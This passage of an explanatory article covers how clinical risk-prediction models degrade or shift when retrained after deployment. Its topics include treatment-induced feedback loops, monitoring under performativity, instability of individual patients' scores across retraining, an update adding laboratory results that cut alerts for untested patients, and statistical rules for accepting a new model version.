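| Retrain a mortality model once after use | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Build a mortality model after a kidney-injury model has been in use | 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Use a mortality model and a kidney-injury model together | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

These losses are relative. An earlier version, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives the underlying values. In the worst retraining result, specificity fell 38.6%, from 0.44 to 0.27, so the model flagged 73 of every 100 patients who would survive, up from 56. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. These figures come from a single update, and the model's specificity varied widely from one period to the next. Averaged over all the updates, specificity at the same setting fell 20%, from 0.60 to 0.48. Most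 of the decline came in the first two or three rounds.

The results depend on what the researchers assumed about clinicians. They varied the share of correct alerts that led clinicians to prevent the event, from 0 to 75%. The 0.27 comes from the lowest setting above zero, 5%. They also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly called low-risk died of neglect because staff relied on the prediction. In a unit with 10,000 patients and a 10% death rate, a 5% success rate would prevent about 45 deaths and 1% neglect would add about 40, so neglect would alter nearly as many records as successful treatment. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining impaired the model even without neglect, but the neglect assumption may account for part of the loss.

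The second scenario shows how one model can make another less accurate. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data for the new mortality model, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. If the kidney-injury model helped clinicians prevent half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the training data. The patients' earlier measurements stayed the same, so the new model trained on people who had looked close to death but survived, and its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

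In the third scenario, neither model was retrained. Acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition, so the other model's existing prediction no longer applied. When clinicians acted on 10% of the correct predictions, 118 of 23,053 kidney-injury predictions became invalid. When they acted on 75%, 5,841 did, or about a quarter. Running both models again after each change in treatment would solve this, but it requires new measurements and can be expensive.

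Evidence from a live system suggests a smaller effect. CHARTwatch predicts deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. The closest simulated setting was one in which alerts prevented about 10% of the deteriorations they correctly predicted. At that rate, each retraining changed the AUROC by less than 0.02, though the losses added up over repeated updates.

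In the formula above, a 10% rate turns a true risk of 40% into a recorded risk of 36%, so those patients would keep their alerts at a threshold of 30%. Patients with a true risk between 30% and about 33% would lose their alerts. These are ward patients, and more patients would lose alerts if the treatment worked better or the unit followed its alerts more closely. The evidence supports a real but probably modest effect at each update, and Vaid's larger figures are better treated as a warning of what could happen than as a forecast.

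### Why the usual measures mislead

A feedback loop also affects monitoring, even if nobody retrains the model. The alert in the earlier example caught 56 of 70 sepsis cases among 1,000 emergency patients. Suppose early treatment now prevents half of those 56.

| | Without the added treatment | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by sepsis | 56 | 28 |
| Alerts not followed by sepsis | 140 | 168 |
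| Sepsis without an alert | 14 | 14 |
| Positive predictive value | 29% | 14% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| O/E ratio, if the model was calibrated | 1.0 | 0.6 |

When doctors act on an alert and prevent a case, the alert looks like a false alarm in the data. A control chart would flag the apparent decline in performance, and a plan like COMPOSER's, which calls for retraining when sensitivity or positive predictive value falls too far, could lead the hospital to weaken an alert that was saving patients. The bias can also make a model look better than it is, if alerts prompt the cultures and antibiotics that define a recorded case. This may have happened slightly with version 2 of Epic's model.

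A model's good results can also be misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from cancer care. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients, so it uses a model to predict survival from the tumour's growth rate and treats only the patients expected to live longest. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy withholds it from the patients it would help.

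In an invented example, half the patients have fast-growing tumours. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive for six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. Under the new policy, six-month survival with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the groups has widened, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

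Whether a change in AUROC is good news depends on whom doctors treat and on what they did before:

| Doctors use the model to treat | Before the model | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody got the treatment | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody got it | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody got it | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody got it | Harm | Benefit |

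The table assumes a simple setting with one yes-or-no characteristic and an unchanged mix of patients. Most hospitals already treat some patients and not others, so they cannot find their own situation in the table. But most acute-care alerts add treatment for high-risk patients, as in the first row, where a falling AUROC can be a sign of success.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, using it did not change outcomes. In the 40% example, the original model stays calibrated only if 40 in 100 patients still deteriorate, which means that the alerts achieved nothing. Outside the proof's assumptions, a shift in the patient mix could hide a benefit by cancelling it out. Still, a steady O/E ratio after launch is a weaker reassurance than it appears.

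### How to monitor a model when treatment changes outcomes

One option is to check predictions only on patients who did not receive the extra treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* why this can fail. Doctors treat mostly high-risk patients, so the untreated group is mostly low-risk. Overall measures such as the error rate then describe the wrong population, and a real decline in the model's performance can take much longer to detect.

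Checking calibration among untreated patients at a given score is safer. Suppose that 100 patients have a score of 40% and doctors treat 70 of them. If the doctors' choice was unrelated to risk beyond the score, the other 30 are representative, and about 12 of them should deteriorate if the score is accurate. But doctors often leave out patients who look better at the bedside, so perhaps only 25% of the untreated deteriorate. The check is then off by 15 percentage points, but if that gap stays constant, a later rise from 25% to 35% still reflects a real rise in risk. Feng and colleagues prove that standard monitoring of the untreated patients is valid in either case, and they built a CUSUM chart for it that allows for changes in the model and in how often doctors treat.

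The constant gap is a strong assumption. Clinicians' responses to TREWS, the sepsis system, depended on their earlier experience with it, so the kind of patient doctors leave untreated may change as their trust grows. The method also has little data when an alert works well, because few high-scoring patients go untreated. Weighting can make those few represent the rest. If doctors leave one in ten patients untreated at a given score, each untreated patient counts ten times. But if doctors treat everyone above the threshold, that group has no untreated patients to weight.

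*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways a hospital could monitor a model, using hospital readmission predictions as an example. Average positive and negative predictive values are easy to interpret but can hide poor performance in a subgroup. A test for overconfident predictions in any subgroup is more sensitive, but it may raise an alarm about very few patients or about a flaw the model always had. Each option can use either routine records or data from patients whose treatment the hospital assigned at random.

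Randomly assigning an intervention gives the cleanest test of a model's predictions. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, used a Michigan trial that randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive a follow-up phone call or no call. Using the patients who weren't called, they could measure how well a model predicts readmission when nobody intervenes. To use the other half of the data too, they estimated each called patient's risk of readmission without the call. A patient with an estimated risk of 40% then counts as 0.4 of a readmission and 0.6 of a non-readmission. They combined the resulting performance estimate with a second one based on the effect of the calls. In tests on simulated and real data, the combined method chose the better of two models more reliably than using the uncalled patients alone.

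### What can a hospital do about it?

Vaid and colleagues recommend recording whether clinicians acted on each prediction, because most other remedies require knowing which patients an alert affected. Keeping this log takes staff time, and it doesn't show whether doctors would have done the same thing without the alert. In a 2022 study, Adam and colleagues suggest asking doctors for their opinion just before and just after they see the score, for a random sample of patients to avoid disrupting work. Vaid and colleagues also tried using the log as a model input, but the models tended to rely on it too heavily, and their accuracy on later patients fell.

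Hospitals can leave affected patients out of retraining. In both studies by Adam and colleagues, dropping every patient whom the model had flagged worked best against self-fulfilling errors. But this also removes the most informative patients. In the sepsis example, it would remove 56 of the 70 cases and leave 14 among 804 patients, all of which the model had missed. Colacci and colleagues dropped only flagged patients who did not deteriorate, and found that this may help. In the 40% example, however, that rule would discard 80 patients and keep the 20 who deteriorated, so the risk in the new records alone would appear to be 100%. A hospital that uses this rule needs to check calibration carefully.

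A model can correct for treatment by using the treatment's estimated effect to work out the risk patients would have faced without it. If a treatment halves the risk and everyone in a group received it, a recorded risk of 20% implies an untreated risk of 40%. But if the treatment actually cuts the risk by only a third, the untreated risk is 30%, and the correction overshoots by 10 percentage points. Estimating the effect from the hospital's own records is risky because doctors are more likely to treat sicker patients, which can make a useful treatment look harmful. The approach suits a single treatment whose effect has been measured well in trials. It works poorly for a sepsis alert because the response may include fluids, antibiotics, closer observation and a transfer.

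Developers can keep training on data from before the launch, which the model did not influence and which is already on file. In the 40% example, at least half the training patients must come from before the launch to keep the estimate at 30% or more. That share becomes harder to maintain every year, and the old records go out of date. Freezing the model avoids the feedback loop completely but leaves it exposed to ordinary drift.

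Liley and colleagues propose a hold-out set, a random group of patients whose care the score does not influence. Their outcomes show the current risk without the alert, and the hospital can recalibrate or retrain the model on them. However, these patients miss the benefit of the alert. Collecting 100 sepsis cases, roughly enough to correct an intercept, takes about 1,430 emergency patients. The alert would have caught about 80 of those cases, so if treatment prevents half, hiding the scores means 40 more people develop sepsis. A department that sees 200 patients a day and hides 5% of the scores would need nearly five months to collect these cases, and a small intensive care unit would need years.

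When a score is hidden, doctors still examine the patient and treat them as they think best. But staff who have learned from earlier alerts may treat similar patients the same way even without a score, so the data may still partly reflect the model's influence. Adam and colleagues object that doctors would lose trust in a system that behaves differently for two similar patients. This objection is weaker if staff know in advance that the hospital hides some scores at random.

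Whether it is ethical to hide scores from a random group of patients depends on what is known about the alert. If nobody has shown that it helps, the hold-out group can also test whether it does, and patients without the score may lose nothing. COMPOSER's launch, which had no comparison group from the same months, would have been a good opportunity for such a test. Once a trial has shown that an alert saves lives, hiding it knowingly exposes some patients to avoidable harm for the benefit of later ones. But hiding no scores can do more harm if it leads to a faulty update. In the first example, hiding 5% of the scores leads to one additional deterioration per 100 high-risk patients, compared with 20 if a faulty update removes the alert for everyone. This justifies a small hold-out group only when the model needs an update and the other remedies are not good enough.

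The Michigan trial went ahead without consent because the university's ethics board classed the random assignment of an existing phone service as quality improvement. Hiding a warning of septic shock is far riskier, so a hospital should not assume that the same exemption applies. Any such trial should at least have an independent ethics review, a fixed end date and a rule for stopping early if the patients without scores do worse.

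## Why do individual patients' scores change when a model is retrained?

Retraining a model, even on sound data, can change a patient's score when nothing about the patient has changed. Suppose a woman in the emergency department has a predicted risk of 14%. The hospital installs a retrained model overnight, and the same measurements now give 8%. If the alert threshold is 10%, she no longer triggers an alert. This is called a flip, which is any change an update causes in a patient's predicted class or in the order of two patients' scores. Flips can come from different training patients, randomness in training, or new inputs.

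### Equally accurate models, different risks

AUROC gives the share of patient pairs a model ranks correctly, but not which pairs. If two models each rank 80% of pairs correctly and have no errors in common, they disagree on 40% of pairs.

*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) describes a comparison of two intensive care mortality scores, APACHE II and MPM II, in 11,320 patients. The scores had similar discrimination and calibration, and their predictions differed by only one percentage point on average. But their predictions for individual patients agreed poorly.

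In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) built five models to estimate the risk of a blood clot in the leg, using the same 6,087 patients with suspected clots and the same six inputs. Three of the models had an AUROC of 0.84, but they gave one patient risks of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, which fall on both sides of the 2% threshold that doctors commonly use. At that threshold, logistic regression detected 98% of clots and correctly ruled out a clot in 31% of patients without one, while a neural network detected 82% and correctly ruled out 75%.

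Yusufujiang and colleagues describe both of those models as well calibrated. But about 5% of the patients whom the neural network placed below the 2% threshold had a clot, so its probabilities must have been too low in the range that matters for the decision. Some disagreement between models therefore comes from miscalibration, which a hospital can find and correct, but the rest remains even when both models are calibrated.

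### How far could a patient's risk have moved?

A hospital normally has one model and cannot see what other training patients would have produced. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, propose a check that uses bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. Use the model to predict the risk of each of the N patients in its training data.
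2. Draw N patients at random from the same data, putting each one back after drawing. Some appear several times, and about a third do not appear at all.
3. Build a new model on this sample, repeating every step of the original procedure, including any selection of inputs.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every original patient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.

Each patient then has one original prediction, p, and B bootstrap predictions, p₁ to p_B. The average distance between them is the patient's mean absolute prediction error:

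MAPE = (|p₁ − p| + |p₂ − p| + … + |p_B − p|) / B

The classification instability index is the share of bootstrap models that put the patient on the other side of the alert threshold.

Riley and Collins tried this on GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack treatment in which 2,851 of 40,830 patients died within 30 days. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) used the same data. All the models in this table are logistic regressions with seven or eight inputs.

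| Training data | Average MAPE | One patient's original risk | Range across bootstrap models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,830 patients, 2,851 deaths | 0.3 points | 20% | 15% to 25% |
| 752 patients, 53 deaths | 1.9 points | 40% | 20% to 60% |
| 500 patients, 35 deaths | 2.3 points | 20% | about 0% to 80% |
| 300 patients, 21 deaths | 3.0 points | 50% | 10% to 80% |

The AUROC barely reflects these changes in individual scores. Among the models trained on 500 patients, 95% had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.82, because errors in individual predictions largely cancel out across all patients. The 752 patients in the second row are the minimum that a standard sample-size formula recommends for a model with seven inputs. A sample of that size makes the average prediction reliable, but not the prediction for each patient.

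These sample sizes are close to what a hospital has when it retrains on recent patients only, as in the lung-transplant study. How much scores change also depends on the modelling method. On the 752 patients, a random forest with its software's default settings had an average MAPE of 4.7 points, and limiting the depth of its trees reduced this to 1.9. When Riley and Collins held back 300 of the patients to recalibrate the forest, the average MAPE rose to 4.5, because there was then too little data for both fitting and recalibration.

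The check measures how much predictions depend on which patients happened to be in the sample, assuming the population stays the same, so it cannot show how far predictions will move when treatments or record systems change.

### Training twice on the same data

Retraining a neural network on the same patients can change its predictions. Training starts from random weights and processes the patients in random order, so each run ends with different weights. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order.

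Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, measured the effect using Stanford's hospital records. Their models predicted, once a month, which people would have an emergency hospital admission in the next 30 days. This is outpatient planning, not emergency-department care. A care manager would contact the K people at highest risk. The researchers trained the same network ten times on the same data, changing only the seed, and compared the lists using the Jaccard index:

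J = (people on both lists) / (people on at least one list)

Two lists of 100 people that share 80 have a Jaccard index of 80/120 ≈ 0.67. The networks' lists overlapped less than those from logistic regression at every list length, and the shortest lists overlapped least. On a list of 30 people, the share of women varied by about 10 percentage points between runs, although the AUROC hardly changed.

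Kendall's τ compares the whole ranking:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

For emergency admissions from any cause, the average Kendall's τ between two runs of the network was 0.93, so about 3% of pairs of scores changed order. For diabetes admissions, τ was 0.59 and about a fifth of pairs changed order. Only 701 of some five million training predictions preceded a diabetes admission, so the network had few examples to learn from.

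Averaging the predictions of ten networks raised τ for emergency admissions to 0.98, above the 0.96 for logistic regression, and left the AUROC at 0.911. This requires training, storing and running ten models. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) instead uses bootstrapping during training to make a single model more stable, partly because a single model is easier to interpret than an average of many.

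Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the effect of the seed from the effect of the training patients. They built each model 100 times and recorded the width of the range that held the middle 95% of a patient's predictions. For simulated patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the widths were:

| Model | New sample of 500 patients each time | Same 500 patients, new seed each time | New sample of 5,000 patients each time |
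|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26 points | 0 points | 8 points |
| Two-layer neural network | 49 points | 14 points | 15 points |

All these models had similar accuracy. Miller and Blume call the effect of the seed comparable to that of new training patients, but with 500 patients the seed's effect was only slightly more than a quarter as large. Still, 14 points is a wide range to result from chance, and standard logistic regression avoids this variation entirely.

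A wide range of scores across retrained models matters most for patients near the alert threshold. Miller and Blume define a patient's decision flip rate as the share of pairs of retrained models that disagree about whether the patient is above the threshold. If a share q of the models flags the patient, the rate is approximately 2q(1 − q), which is about 50% when half the models flag the patient and 18% when 90% do. In the heart-attack data, the neural network's predictions varied most for patients at high risk, far above the 7% threshold. Much of that variation therefore changed no decision.

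Models that differ only in their random seed can also respond differently to a change in the hospital. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes networks that predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours. When the researchers altered the recorded time of day and the mix of laboratory tests, many predictions flipped, largely in different patients for each network.

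### Why this limits trust

Clinicians learn from experience which kinds of patients a model is reliable for. An update can make that knowledge out of date even if it raises the AUROC, because the new model may be wrong about kinds of patients the old one got right. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) cites studies in which such new errors made people and models perform worse together.

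Miller and Blume add that doctors' scepticism about AI may have a better basis than lack of technical knowledge or dislike of change. If a patient's predicted risk depends partly on a random seed, a doctor has good reason not to base a treatment decision on the exact figure. Explanations of individual predictions have the same weakness, since the list of measurements that raised a patient's score can change with each retraining. These are arguments about what clinicians should think, and neither Ötles and colleagues nor Miller and Blume asked clinicians how they respond when scores change.

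An unstable model can still be useful. Riley and colleagues point out that prescribing statins to everyone with a predicted risk of cardiovascular disease above 10% may still reduce disease in the population, even if the model is unreliable about which patients fall just above that threshold. Instability is a bigger problem when a doctor uses the score to decide how to treat one patient.

### Counting flips and corrections

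The simplest measure of change counts the patients whose predicted class differs between the old and the new model:

Flip rate = (patients whose predicted class changes) / (all patients)

This measure treats corrected errors and new errors alike. An older measure, backwards trust compatibility, reflects only new errors. It is the share of patients classified correctly by the old model whom the new model also classifies correctly. But it depends on the classification threshold, and many uses of risk scores have no fixed threshold. For example, an emergency department may act on its ten highest-risk patients when it is full and its twenty highest-risk patients when it is quiet.

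Ötles and colleagues therefore propose a measure based on ranking. Take every pair made up of one patient who had the event and one who did not, as for the AUROC. Rank-based compatibility is

Cᴿ = (pairs that both models rank correctly) / (pairs that the old model ranks correctly)

In their example, 11 patients form 30 such pairs. The old model ranks 26 pairs correctly. The new model ranks 28 correctly, including 25 of those 26, so Cᴿ = 25/26 ≈ 0.96. The update corrected three of the four old errors and introduced one new error.

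A better AUROC guarantees surprisingly little compatibility. If the new model misorders a share 1 − AUROC_new of all pairs, the worst case is that the old model had ranked every one of them correctly. This gives a lower limit:

Cᴿ ≥ (AUROC_old + AUROC_new − 1) / AUROC_old

When the AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.85, Cᴿ could be as low as 0.81, which would mean that the update reversed almost a fifth of the old model's correct rankings.

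Compatibility does not count corrections, so a new model that copies the old one has a perfect Cᴿ of 1. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, therefore report two numbers together. "Flipped" is 1 − Cᴿ, the share of correctly ranked pairs that the update reverses, and "fixed" is the share of wrongly ranked pairs that it corrects. Together they determine the change in AUROC:

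AUROC_new − AUROC_old = (1 − AUROC_old) × fixed − AUROC_old × flipped

Rank-based compatibility can also miss changes that matter for alerts. Changing only a model's intercept keeps every pair of patients in the same order, so Cᴿ is 1, but it can stop alerts for some patients, as in the earlier recalibration example. Ötles and colleagues suggest using the threshold-based measure for systems that send alerts and the rank-based one for tools that sort patients.

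### Training a model to keep its correct rankings

A developer can build compatibility into the training. Ötles and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of two errors:

Loss = α × (prediction error) + (1 − α) × (1 − smoothed Cᴿ)

The prediction error is the usual log loss. The smoothing is necessary because training moves the weights in small steps, and Cᴿ changes only when two patients swap places. The method replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a pair is in the right order with a value that rises gradually from 0 to 1:

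1 / (1 + exp(−s × d))

Here d is the predicted risk of the patient who had the event minus that of the patient who did not, and s sets how sharply the value rises. With α = 1, the developer ignores compatibility, and lower values of α give it more weight.

Ötles and colleagues tested the loss on 8,577 intensive-care patients from the Boston database, using data from the first 48 hours to predict death in hospital. They trained the old model on 1,000 patients and the update on 5,000, and repeated the experiment 40 times. With equal weights, the loss raised Cᴿ from 0.947 for ordinary updates to 0.966, so the share of reversed pairs fell from 5.3% to 3.4%.

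The AUROC was 0.009 lower, which was not statistically significant. However, the confidence interval ran from a decrease of 0.030 to an increase of 0.011, so the experiment was too small to rule out a real decrease. Siddappa and colleagues did find a decrease in their much larger emergency data. When they updated a model that predicts admission by adding laboratory results, the compatibility loss lowered the AUROC by 0.012, with an interval of 0.012 to 0.013.

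### Which training patients give the steadiest predictions?

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied retraining with outpatient glucose-monitor data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. They used a logistic regression to predict which weeks would have more than three episodes of very high blood sugar. They divided the patients into six groups by date and compared never retraining, retraining on the newest group, retraining on all earlier patients, and retraining on a random sample of earlier patients about as large as one group.

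The table shows ranges across four separate analyses, by sex, age, carer's education and family income. Arbitrariness measures how much models refitted on resampled data disagree with each other. The last four columns give the difference in sensitivity between the two groups compared, such as boys and girls.

| Strategy | AUROC | Arbitrariness | Sex gap | Age gap | Education gap | Income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
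| Never retrain | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Newest group only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Random sample of earlier patients | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All earlier patients | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that training on only the newest patients made predictions least stable and widened the gaps between groups. Compared with training on all earlier patients, it widened the gaps for age, education and income. For sex, though, the gap was the smallest of the four, and never retraining was about as unstable. A random sample no larger than the newest group gave a better AUROC, so the newest group performed worse partly because it covered a narrow range of patients, not only because it was small. Training on all the data reduced arbitrariness further.

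Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one retraining to the next. Flips were more common among girls, older children and those from poorer or less educated families, but the groups were small and the differences were at most a few percentage points. The model's AUROC of 0.65 is low, and results could differ for a stronger model or for emergency patients.

### What happens when an update adds a blood test?

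The old and new models discussed so far used the same inputs. Hospitals also update models by adding a data source, and some patients will have no data from it. Siddappa and colleagues studied this using 78,475 adult emergency visits to one US academic hospital between 2020 and 2022. The models predicted three hours after arrival whether the patient would be admitted, which happened in 45% of visits.

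The old model used triage information and monitored vital signs. The researchers compared two ways of updating it on the same patients. Ordinary retraining kept the same inputs. The other update added 25 common laboratory results and a marker for whether the patient had any. By three hours, 83% of patients had at least one result. The share was 92% among those later admitted and 77% among the others.

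Adding laboratory results raised the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.802. If staff reviewed the 20% of patients with the highest scores, they would catch 38.4% of all admitted patients, up from 35.9% with ordinary retraining. But they would catch only 4.2% of admitted patients without laboratory results, down from 18.8%. A typical test set of 23,600 visits had about 889 such patients, and the number in the top 20% fell from 167 to 38. For each one who dropped out of the top 20%, about three more admitted patients with results entered it.

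The model had no new measurements for the patients without results, yet their scores changed relative to everyone else's. The update is a logistic regression of this form:

logit(p) = b + w·x + v × h + u·(h × z)

Here x holds the old inputs, h is 1 if the patient has laboratory results and 0 otherwise, and z holds the results. For two untested patients, the last two terms are zero, so their order depends only on the weights w. Training re-estimated those weights together with the new ones, and the weight on age, for example, fell from 0.55 to 0.41. Older patients have tests more often, so the laboratory results and the marker h probably now provide part of the information that age used to provide. Untested patients' scores lose that part because the new terms are zero for them.

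The laboratory update reordered patients modestly. Among pairs of untested patients, it reversed 5.7% of the old model's correct rankings and corrected 14.2% of the wrong ones. These figures imply that the old model ranked about 73% of the pairs correctly, so the update corrected about 3.8% of all pairs and made about 4.2% wrong. It therefore moved many untested patients but ranked them slightly worse overall. Among pairs in which both patients had laboratory results, it corrected 34.5% of the old model's errors.

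Most of the lost alerts had another cause, which the researchers found by training partial versions of the update:

| Model | Admitted patients without results caught by the top-20% list |
|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 18.8% |
| Random numbers in place of laboratory results, no marker | 18.7% |
| Laboratory results, no marker | 11.6% |
| Marker only | 9.6% |
| Laboratory results and marker | 4.2% |

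A doctor who has not ordered a blood test within three hours usually thinks the patient is not very ill. The updated model learned this pattern and lowered the scores of all untested patients. The lower scores were more accurate on average, since 22.7% of these patients were admitted, while ordinary retraining predicted 33.9% and the update predicted 26.7%. Calibration improved for the patients who lost their alerts, so a hospital that checked only AUROC and calibration would have approved the update without noticing the lost alerts.

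Whether a lost alert harms the patient depends partly on what the model predicts. Doctors decide on admission, and they may order tests because they already plan to admit someone, so the updated model may partly have learned their intentions. The researchers therefore also predicted a clinical outcome, intensive care or death, which followed 2.3% of visits. Among patients with this outcome who had no test results, a top-5% list caught 22.7% after the update, compared with 30.7% after ordinary retraining. This loss is smaller than the one for admission, and the estimate is based on about 24 patients per test set. The loss came from the laboratory values and the marker made little difference, so deleting the marker is not a dependable remedy.

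The main finding held up in other tests. Boosted trees, which can treat tested and untested patients separately, caused little extra reordering but flagged only 6.0% of untested admitted patients, down from 20.3%. Adding the text of chest X-ray reports, which did not improve the AUROC, caused almost no extra reordering. Siddappa and colleagues repeated the laboratory experiments on 100,000 stays at a second US hospital. They wrote down four predictions before training any model there, and all four held. The top-20% list included 4.9% of admitted patients without results, compared with 22.6% after ordinary retraining.

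The catch rate fell in every race, age, sex and insurance group. At the second hospital, the proportional drop was largest for Black patients, from 14.9% to 1.6%. They were also the least likely to have had a test by three hours (62%, compared with 69% of White patients). An update that lowers the scores of untested patients therefore carries any inequality in testing into the scores.

### Separate thresholds for tested and untested patients

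Changes to the model itself recovered only part of the drop. With the compatibility loss, the list caught 11.3% of admitted patients without results. Using the old model's score for untested patients and the new score for the rest caught 13.9%. In another version, the researchers froze the old model and added a separate term for the laboratory data. Untested patients stayed in the same order relative to one another, so compatibility among them was perfect, but the list caught only 7.3% because patients with results had moved above them.

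Separate thresholds for tested and untested patients deal with this directly. The hospital keeps the new scores but reserves about 6% of the list for untested patients, the same share they had under ordinary retraining. It fills those places with the highest-scoring untested patients and the rest with the highest-scoring tested patients.

| Top-20% list for admission | Ordinary retraining | Laboratory update | Update with separate thresholds |
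|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital: untested admitted patients caught | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| First hospital: all admitted patients caught | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| First hospital: alerts followed by admission | 80.2% | 85.8% | 85.0% |
| Second hospital: untested admitted patients caught | 22.6% | 4.9% | 22.4% |
| Second hospital: all admitted patients caught | 37.8% | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| Second hospital: alerts followed by admission | 77.2% | 82.8% | 81.8% |

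For intensive care or death at the first hospital, separate thresholds recovered most of the loss, catching 27.8% of untested patients compared with 30.7% after ordinary retraining. They did not help every group equally. Among untested Black patients at the first hospital, the admission list caught 11.7%, still below the 14.2% caught after ordinary retraining.

How much of the list to reserve for untested patients depends on priorities, and the old share is only a convenient starting point. After ordinary retraining, the list caught untested admitted patients at roughly the rate of a list drawn at random, which is too low to be worth protecting. Doubling untested patients' share of the list raised that rate to 32.2% and lowered the overall catch rate only from 38.1% to 37.2%. That may be a good trade-off, since an alert probably adds more for a patient nobody has yet examined closely than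 for one whose blood results are already available. Siddappa and colleagues simulated these updates on past records, though, so the results measure missed alerts, not harm to patients.

### How much should scores change?

Never updating a model would keep every score stable, including the wrong ones. If the replacement for version 1 of Epic's sepsis model had ranked patients in Michigan the same way, it would have failed there too. Compatibility with an old model justifies tradeoffs only where the old model was good.

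A loss designed to protect only correct rankings can still hinder corrections, because it limits how far the weights can move. In the admission experiment, the compatibility loss reduced the share of old errors corrected among untested patients from 14.2% to 5.6%, a result that a hospital reporting only Cᴿ would have counted as a success.

The reason a patient's score changes matters more than the size of the change. If her score rises because the new model can use her lactate result, her doctor can look at the result and judge whether the rise makes sense, but the doctor learns nothing from a rise caused by a different random seed. A hospital can reduce the changes caused by random seeds, and keep those caused by new information, by training on more patients, averaging several networks, or choosing logistic regression when it is equally accurate. If the model still ranks patients well and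 only its probabilities are wrong, recalibration is enough.

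## How is a new version tested before it replaces the old one?

A hospital that has retrained its model has to choose between the old version and the new one. Installing the new version whenever it scores better on validation data, meaning patients kept out of training, is risky because developers usually try many candidates and keep the best, which makes that candidate look better than it is. When the hospital updates repeatedly, the small losses from mistaken approvals also add up.

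### Why the best candidate looks better than it is

Suppose two candidate updates perform exactly as well as the current model. On the validation patients, chance makes each one look a point better or a point worse, with equal probability. At least one looks better three times out of four, so the better-looking candidate shows an average gain of half a point. With 20 independent candidates whose measured gains vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best shows an average gain of about 1.9 points, although none is an improvement. In general, if Δ(c) is the measured gain of candidate c and E is the average over possible validation samples,

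E[ largest Δ(c) ] ≥ largest E[ Δ(c) ]

When a hospital picks the candidate with the largest measured gain, that gain is, on average, at least as large as the real gain of the best candidate. The gap tends to grow with the number of candidates, and every threshold, training window or set of inputs that someone tries counts as one.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often an improved validation score misleads developers. The study covered 76 real datasets and clinical tasks, most of them from outside acute care, and a large set of synthetic tasks. Sunaryono accepted every update that improved the validation score, then scored it on separate data. Depending on the collection of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates did no better than the model they replaced. The share was 38% to 64% among updates with a measured gain of at most 0.5 points, and 0% to 4% among those with a gain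 above 2 points.

### Choosing on some patients and judging on others

BRIDGE is a rule for accepting or refusing one update using only data that already have outcomes. In its standard form, developers fit the candidate models on 630 records and keep another 1,800 for the decision:

1. Split the 1,800 records into three folds of 600.
2. Choose the best candidate on two folds, and compare it with the current model on the third. Repeat until each fold has served once as the judge.
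3. Pool the three comparisons, draw 20,000 bootstrap samples from them, and calculate the gain in each sample.
4. Accept the update only if the 5th percentile of these gains exceeds a margin of 0.5 points.
5. After accepting, choose the candidate again on all 1,800 records and install that one.

A measured gain of 1.5 points passes if its standard error is 0.5 points, because the 5th percentile of the gain is then about 0.7. If the standard error is 1 point, the 5th percentile is below zero and the hospital keeps the old model.

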